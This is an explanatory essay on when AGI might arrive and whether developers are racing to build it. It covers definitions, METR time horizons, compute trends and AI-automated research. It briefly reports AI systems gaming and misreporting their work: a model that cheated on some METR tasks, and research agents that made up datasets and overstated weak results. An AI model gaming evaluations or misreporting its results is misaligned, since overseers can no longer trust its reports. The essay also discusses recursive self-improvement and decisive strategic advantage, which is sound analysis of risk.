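# When AGI might arrive, and whether developers are in a race to build it

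## What AGI, a timeline and a race mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at most cognitive work. Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition in 1997, and around 2007 Ben Goertzel introduced the term as the opposite of "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Few organisations planned around AGI then. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write in *From AGI to ASI* that within a decade human-level AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

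A few companies train models at or near the frontier, the highest level of capability anyone has reached. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and ByteDance. Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

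People who watch AI companies disagree about when AGI will arrive, whether anyone is racing to build it, and whether such a race could ever finish. Part of the disagreement arises because they use "AGI", "timeline" and "race" in different senses without saying which they mean.

### Which AGI?

OpenAI's Charter, the company's mission statement, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, this requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing every step. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that to meet this definition, employers would have to prefer hiring the AI over a person for almost any job.

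Researchers at Google DeepMind instead divide AGI into levels. In their "Levels of AGI", whose thresholds *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) restates, an AI that performs like an unskilled person across a broad range of tasks is "Emerging" AGI. "Competent" AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" AGI the 90th and "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI must outperform everyone. Comparing an AI with skilled adults sets a much higher bar than comparing it with people in general, since a chatbot that translates French better than a randomly chosen person may still be worse than a professional translator.

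*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with versions of the tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities, including reasoning and visual processing, and each is worth ten points. An AGI would score 100. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience.

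People can agree on every fact about GPT-5 and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was unclear under economic definitions, because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. He did all the scoring himself and nobody has repeated it, so the details should not carry much weight. But the contrast is also clear from GPT-5's own scores, which beat the well-educated adult's at *many* tasks but do not match them across *all ten* abilities.

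The argument resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", although the company made no formal claim. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, without defining it. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded that such announcements confuse the debate and that Astra still falls short of the conventional definitions.

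The best evidence for counting Astra as AGI comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which makes the puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it counts how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player wins. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 99.9% in a set-up that preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the more generous set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which puts it at or above human level on one measure of learning efficiency.

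The economic evidence is weaker. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, and 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks. Neither score shows that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. ARC Prize says its puzzles have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world, so it declines to call Astra AGI.

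Some writers would rather drop the term "AGI". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, because abilities arrive unevenly, and that governments should watch for particular ones: sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. The forecasting group AI Futures uses milestones such as the "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a developer's whole software engineering staff. Any forecast date has to come with a definition of the milestone. A forecaster who requires AI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain will name a later year than one who uses DeepMind's "Competent" level, even if both expect the same progress.

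### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or another named milestone, arrives. "Short timelines" are those that put most of the probability within a few years. The easiest way to picture one is as a hundred points of belief that a forecaster spreads over the future, with some points left over for "never". Here is an invented forecaster, speaking in late 2026:

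| Period | Chance of arrival in each year | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 22% |
| 2030 | 8% | 30% |
| 2031–2035 | 3% | 45% |
| 2036–2040 | 2% | 55% |
| After 2040 | 35% in all, thinly spread | 90% |
| Never | 10% in all | |

The most likely single year is 2029. The median, the year in which the running total passes one half, is 2038. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 30%. A journalist could truthfully write that this person thinks 2029 the likeliest year for AGI, or that they put it twelve years away, or that they doubt it will come this decade, and readers would take these for three people. The gap comes from the shape of the distribution, which has a hump in the near future and a long tail behind it. The tail drags the median out and leaves the peak where it was. (An average date does not even exist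 for anyone who gives some weight to "never".)

Two people can also share a median but disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive soon. Someone who feels sure that AGI will come between 2036 and 2040 may have a median of 2038 as well, but puts the chance by 2030 at zero. The two forecasts should mean very different things to a government deciding whether to prepare this year. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues argue that compounding growth widens the margins of uncertainty so fast that a mean or median may be of little use to a decision-maker.

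Published forecasts need the same care. Todd puts about 25% on AI that can automate AI research and development before 2029, which leaves about a 75% chance that it will not arrive by then. The wording of the question can matter more than the forecaster's outlook. An older expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound nearly identical. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

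### When competition is a race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that an actor races to AGI if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there faster than the others. They add that a race has a clearly defined goal state, and that "there is no GDP race". Countries compare their growth figures every year and all want to be richer, but no level of GDP ends the comparison.

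Motives are hard to see from outside. A company that spends enormous sums on computing power may want to reach AGI first, or may simply have a lot of customers. But an actor that is racing, on this definition, has two priorities that outsiders can look for evidence of. It will avoid anything that slows its own development, including rules and voluntary restraint, and it will try to slow its competitors.

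Ordinary commercial competition is not a race in this sense, however fast it moves. A better model brings in revenue this quarter, but the runner-up can stay in business for decades. Two drug companies seeking the same patent, however, are in a true race, because the first to file can shut the other out.

An arms race usually has no finish line. Each side builds weapons in response to the other's, and no particular number of missiles means that somebody has won. It stops when a side runs out of money, when both agree to stop, or when they fight. The American and Soviet race to put a person on the moon was different because everyone knew what would count as getting there. Falling behind is more frightening in a race with a finish line because the loss may be permanent, whereas a side that falls behind in an arms race can try to catch up the next year.

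Few participants in the debate distinguish between these. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no single definition of a race, and several of its contributions describe a competition to reach an undefined AGI-enabled weapon. The collection's editors also point to an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five "races" between the United States and China alone. A politician who promises to win the AI race could mean chip sales, military use or AGI.

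A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. If a rival will need until April to match what the best model can do in October, the lead is six months. A lead of that length would bring in some revenue in a contest for customers, but it could decide the outcome of a race if the leader can reach the finish and secure it before the follower catches up.

### What could serve as the finish

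AGI is a poor finish line for a race if nobody can agree on when someone has reached it. People who believe in a race therefore tend to treat something AGI would bring about as the finish line instead, and there are two main candidates.

One possible goal state of the race is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had "complete world domination" in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is the only clear goal state, because without it the losers may eventually catch up. The reasoning is that AGI would do most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems working together would speed up economic growth and technological progress. The resulting economic and technological superiority would then become military superiority, leaving rivals no means of resisting.

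Every step is open to dispute, and the two authors question one assumption in particular. The usual argument assumes that at some level of capability, an AI can dominate a rival that is one level behind. Perhaps no such level exists, and domination requires a much larger lead, such as level 30 against level 15. Coming first would then be decisive only if the winner was also very far ahead.

The other candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name "Recursive AI" for a system that can run the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input. Weaker forms come earlier, and Genewein and colleagues think it is plausible that AI already improves the training data for its successors.

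The loop is a candidate because of the kind of growth it could produce. In exponential growth, a quantity C rises at a rate proportional to itself (dC/dt = kC), and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If better AI also raises the growth rate, growth can become hyperbolic. In the simplest case (dC/dt = kC²), each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes six and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings would take twenty-four months in total.

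If a follower is six months behind on the same hyperbolic curve, the leader is twice as capable after eighteen months and five times as capable after twenty-two and a half, even though the lead is still six months. With exponential growth and a doubling time of twelve months, the leader would always be about 1.4 times as capable. If real progress followed the hyperbolic curve, whoever entered the loop first might turn a modest lead into a decisive advantage.

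No physical process reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before then, and they say nobody knows where the bend comes for AI research. An early bend would let the follower catch up once the leader's progress levels off, so the loop would not have ended the race.

### Three questions that come apart

How soon AGI will arrive depends on technology, and trends in capability, computing power and money are relevant evidence. Whether anyone is racing depends on what actors want and do. Whether a race can end depends on what an advantage would let its holder do and how long it would last. The answers influence one another, since a goal that looks close is more tempting to race for, but none of them settles the others.

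Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that racing is in nobody's interest, accept for the sake of argument that AGI may be feasible soon, for example, but deny that a race to build it is under way. Their reasons are that governments invest relatively little in frontier systems, that talent still moves between laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models are open-weight. They were judging the situation in 2025, and their conclusion could be wrong today even if their reasoning was sound.

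The opposite combination is just as coherent. Someone may expect AGI in 2060 and believe that companies are racing now, because the test concerns what drives the companies, and they may have misjudged how far away AGI is. People can also race for a prize that doesn't exist. In the 1530s, three rival expeditions converged on the highlands of Colombia in search of the riches behind the legend of El Dorado. Likewise, someone could think that AI developers are really racing for a decisive advantage, but that none will get it because followers will always copy the leader's methods too quickly.

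## Reasons to expect AGI soon

People who expect AGI within a few years mostly point to trends. Each year AI models complete longer tasks and score higher on many kinds of test, and companies spend more on training them. They argue that if these trends continue until about 2030, models will be able to do most of the work that skilled people do at a computer. Progress may also speed up, because AI has begun to do some of the research that improves AI.

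### Longer tasks

The best-known trend comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured how long a task a model can finish on its own. They paid skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who completed it (the geometric mean, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the result). The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models and drew a curve for each model showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. This length is always measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

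METR's figures start at about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. GPT-4 reached three and a half minutes in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour in February 2025, and GPT-5 about three and a half hours that August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after a time t is

T(t) = T0 × 2^(t/d)

where T0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will manage a project that takes a person a whole working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow 167-fold, which takes about 7.4 doublings.

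The date then depends on the doubling time, d, and estimates of it vary. In METR's revised figures, the horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives about four months for 2024 and 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | Late 2027 |
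| About 4 months | 8-fold | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | Early 2030 |

Even the slowest trend gives a date only about three years away. But the choice of tasks can change the doubling time substantially. When METR (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, steepening the trend between them.

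The recent pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised figures, estimates current growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successful attempts. Companies could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was a small part of the cost of training, but they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a large share of the budget.

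Errors in the horizon itself matter less. If the true figure for February 2026 was 1.2 hours instead of 12, AI would need another 3.3 doublings, which would delay the date by ten months on the fastest trend and by 21 months on the slowest. This is why the METR researchers could say that their forecast would hold despite a tenfold error. They expected that in under a decade, AI would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

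The calculation assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. METR's tasks come with a clear goal and a way to score the result, whereas a year of work at a company involves finding out that the goal was wrong, remembering what colleagues said months earlier and dealing with the effects of one's own early mistakes. BlueDot points out that real jobs rarely divide into self-contained tasks, and that even short tasks depend on context that is hard to give to an AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds far shorter horizons in companies' records of everyday work. Progress could also be faster than the calculation implies. A person who can run a two-month project can often run a year-long one, so an AI that has learnt to plan and correct itself might move from two-month projects to year-long ones faster than the trend.

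METR has struggled to test this because it has too few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR called a 16-hour horizon the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated in some runs, so its estimated horizon depended on how METR counted them. It was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. A forecast of 2,000-hour tasks therefore goes far beyond anything METR has measured.

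Forecasts from trends can also turn out too slow. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at what a model can do without this "chain of thought" (CoT). Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that the time horizon without CoT could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched that September, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in their tests, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the prediction for 2028.

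### Higher scores on many tests

METR mostly tests software work, so its trend might show only that AI is getting better at programming. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) into one score. This allows models to be compared on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

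The best score in Epoch AI's table has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 137. Fourteen months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

The index and METR's horizon imply similar rates of progress. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success, a stricter version of METR's measure. At that ratio, a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days, and METR's data since 2023 give a doubling time of 131 days. Observers derived the rule from models that METR had tested, so the match is not independent confirmation.

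Progress on both measures has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizon 40% faster that October. If AI were already in a runaway loop of recursive self-improvement, growth should keep speeding up, possibly along a hyperbolic curve. Epoch AI compared a hyperbolic curve with several others by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. This looks like a single change of pace when reasoning models arrived.

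Hard benchmarks have also stayed hard for a surprisingly short time. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and others mostly cannot, even with half an hour and a search engine. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023, but by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o1 was about level with the experts. Researchers responded with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by more than 1,000 specialists. BlueDot notes that o1 scored 8% on it and that its successor, o3, scored 20% only months later.

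A model that gets nearly every question on a benchmark right has shown that it can answer that kind of question, but most jobs consist of other tasks. However, someone who expects AGI late has to say which abilities AI will still lack in 2030, and several earlier predictions of this kind proved wrong. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered what would happen to the object.

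### Compute, money and algorithms

A trend is more convincing when its causes are likely to continue. In 2025, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, based his case for AGI by about 2030 on this point.

Todd started with the amount of calculation, or compute, used to train leading models, which had grown more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms also made each unit of compute go about three times further every year. Together, these increased "effective" compute about twelvefold a year, or 300,000-fold in a little over five years. That is the difference in effective compute between GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students in college entrance exams. Todd expected another increase of the same size to be possible by around 2028.

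Large technology companies seemed able to afford a training run of that size. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected that it would cost about $10 billion, and Google, Microsoft and Meta each earned between $50 billion and $100 billion a year in profit. Revenue from frontier models had already passed $10 billion and was more than quadrupling every year, so it might soon cover the cost of training.

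Todd also argued that companies had found new ways to use compute to make models more capable. With reinforcement learning, a developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer and use them to train the next model. That model can solve harder problems, and its solutions provide better training material. DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on compute for this stage of its R1 model, so richer companies could scale it up a thousandfold. They could also let models think for longer, and give them tools and memory for tasks that take many steps.

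From this Todd concluded that by 2028 AI might reason better than people, have expert knowledge in every field and complete projects that take several weeks. But he thought it might remain a tool if it never learnt to handle vague, messy work. He also thought that spending and the research workforce could not keep growing at this rate much beyond 2030, so if AGI has not arrived by about then, progress will probably slow. This is one reason a timeline can have a hump of probability in the next few years and a long tail after it, as the invented forecaster's did.

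The weak point in this argument is the step from compute to usefulness. Increasing compute again by the same factor as from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would not necessarily produce an equally valuable improvement.

OpenAI released new evidence on this in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measure of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 means 47%.

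On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that when OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Small differences in score seem to go with large differences in what a model can do.

The score has recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a score of around 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

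A few months of data are not much to base a slope on, and the drop may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it already had. If that is right, much of the drop is OpenAI catching up, and the line should flatten once it has done so. Pachocki partly agrees. He credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

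In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Abilities could therefore grow quickly even in a year when the score barely moved.

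### AI research done by AI

If AI learns to do AI research, it might itself overcome the remaining obstacles to AGI, because a developer could run a very large number of automated researchers day and night. A forecaster would then only have to predict when AI can automate this one profession, rather than when it will master every kind of cognitive work. Much of the profession's work is programming, which AI already does well.

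Most of the evidence comes from the developers. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% is a rough figure because Anthropic used its own models to estimate it.

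Neither number measures how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The effect could be larger if Claude also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller if researchers spend their time checking its work or waiting for experiments.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

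Two months later, the company published more detailed figures in a second *Research acceleration* post (2026). TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* reports that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The intern may be able to do some jobs that take days, but it still fails at most tasks that take a full workday. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models.

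Even the improvement is hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. It also reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, its coding agent. One said his main idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety still credited people with all the ideas they named.

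In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep their AI agents. The agents' working time per researcher had grown elevenfold since May. Yet OpenAI's in-house version of Epoch's index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch's own index. Either the extra agent work has had little effect so far, or its results will appear in later models.

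### Has AI already sped up its own development?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Naam reports that they estimated the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. If both figures are right, Anthropic's progress would have sped up by only about a fifth without that greater use.

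Outsiders cannot check this properly. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report, explains that Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

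Reinforcement learning, rather than AI agents, may explain the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page that began in 2024), looked at each company's scores on Epoch's index separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a jump of about the same size, but not until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got its speed-up from reinforcement learning a year later. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

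METR saw data that its critics did not, so its estimate deserves weight. But if help from AI were the main cause, other companies with similar agents should speed up too, and the small rise in OpenAI's in-house index is only weak evidence of that. A second jump at a company that had already seen one from reasoning models would be much stronger evidence.

Pachocki bases his argument for expecting such a jump on OpenAI's results in mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on open math problems for more than a year, and when it switched to a better base model, it began getting solutions one after another. He thinks the same could happen in AI research, and that 2027 could conceivably bring "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements".

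That November, Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of problems in algebra, are different. A computer check in Lean is strong evidence that each step is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis. Mowshowitz cites no independent mathematician's assessment of either result.

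Even if both proofs are correct, AI research may not progress in the same way. Researchers can check a proof directly, but they have to run a new training method on expensive chips to find out whether it works. Pachocki accepts that his field relies more on experiments, but he argues that AI researchers have often missed simple insights for years, so there may be plenty left for an AI to find.

Other researchers also take the possibility seriously. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in an interview that November that there could be superintelligent AI researchers within a year. In September, Pachocki had joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others in writing a paper on an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable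 in the coming years, says study* (2026), the paper includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. METR's trend is consistent with a similar date. If long tasks are like short ones, the horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 500 hours, the length of a three-month project, between mid-2027 and the end of 2028.

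## Reasons to expect AGI later

People who expect AGI in the 2030s or later mostly accept the trends in test scores. They doubt that a model that completes long, well-defined software tasks half the time is close to doing a skilled person's job, or that companies can keep paying for progress at the present rate. Their objections imply delays ranging from a year to decades.

### Success half the time

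METR's best-known figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but most employers need more reliable work than that. METR also calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the figure for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, and the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

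Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026, did much better. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* gives METR's estimate of its 80% time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, as three hours. That horizon would have to double about 9.4 times to reach the 2,000 hours of a working year, compared with about 7.4 times for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours.

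| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| About 4 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 196 days | Early 2030 | Spring 2031 |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the date by eight to fifteen months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. The delay is limited because the stricter standard lowers the starting point but leaves the growth rate about the same.

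METR expects the same to hold for still higher standards, but the starting point could be very low. METR publishes no 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Its usual curve, fitted to Opus 4.5's two figures, reaches 99% at about seven seconds. The 50% horizon is more than eleven doublings longer. If horizons double every four months, 99% reliability on year-long projects would arrive nearly four years after 50% reliability, in about 2032. The seven-second estimate is very rough, because a few broken tasks would be enough to distort it. Still, someone who thinks AI must almost never fail can accept METR's whole trend and not expect AGI until the 2030s.

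Reliability matters less when the work is easy to check. A programmer, for example, can test a model's code and ask for another attempt if it fails. But retrying only helps if the model sometimes succeeds. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could get a lot of use out of such a model by learning which tasks are safe to hand over, but it would still need people for the others.

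### Clean tasks and messy work

A two-hour task in METR's tests is one that a freelancer new to the project could do in two hours. Most jobs are messier than these tasks, and METR says that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

The best evidence of the gap comes from OpenAI, which published how often its models complete the research tasks that staff give them. Naam reports that, without help, the models finished 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Naam would have expected that length to be about four hours, 16 times as long, based on GPT-5.6 Sol's general capability. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ but thinks this can't account for such a large gap.

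A sixteenfold gap is only four doublings, so it does not by itself rule out short timelines. A horizon of 15 minutes in July 2026 would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2030 if it doubled every four months. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether the horizon for real work is growing at all. Naam notes that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period, whereas a four-month doubling time would have nearly tripled the horizon between January and July. OpenAI's October figures show more sign of growth, but changes in which tasks researchers hand over could distort either set of results, so neither gives a reliable growth rate.

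Completing an assigned task is also only part of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could do the rest. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full internet access, but it could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

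The human reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed hypotheses close to the authors' own. But they tested these on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed course. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

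Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, were already well-known sceptics of fast timelines. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, the two papers scored far below the borderline, and the reviewers were confident in their scores. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

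The experiment is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 lacked research judgement. It is much weaker evidence about 2028, because companies have released better models since. It also does not show how much faster research would go if people supplied the judgement and AI did all the engineering.

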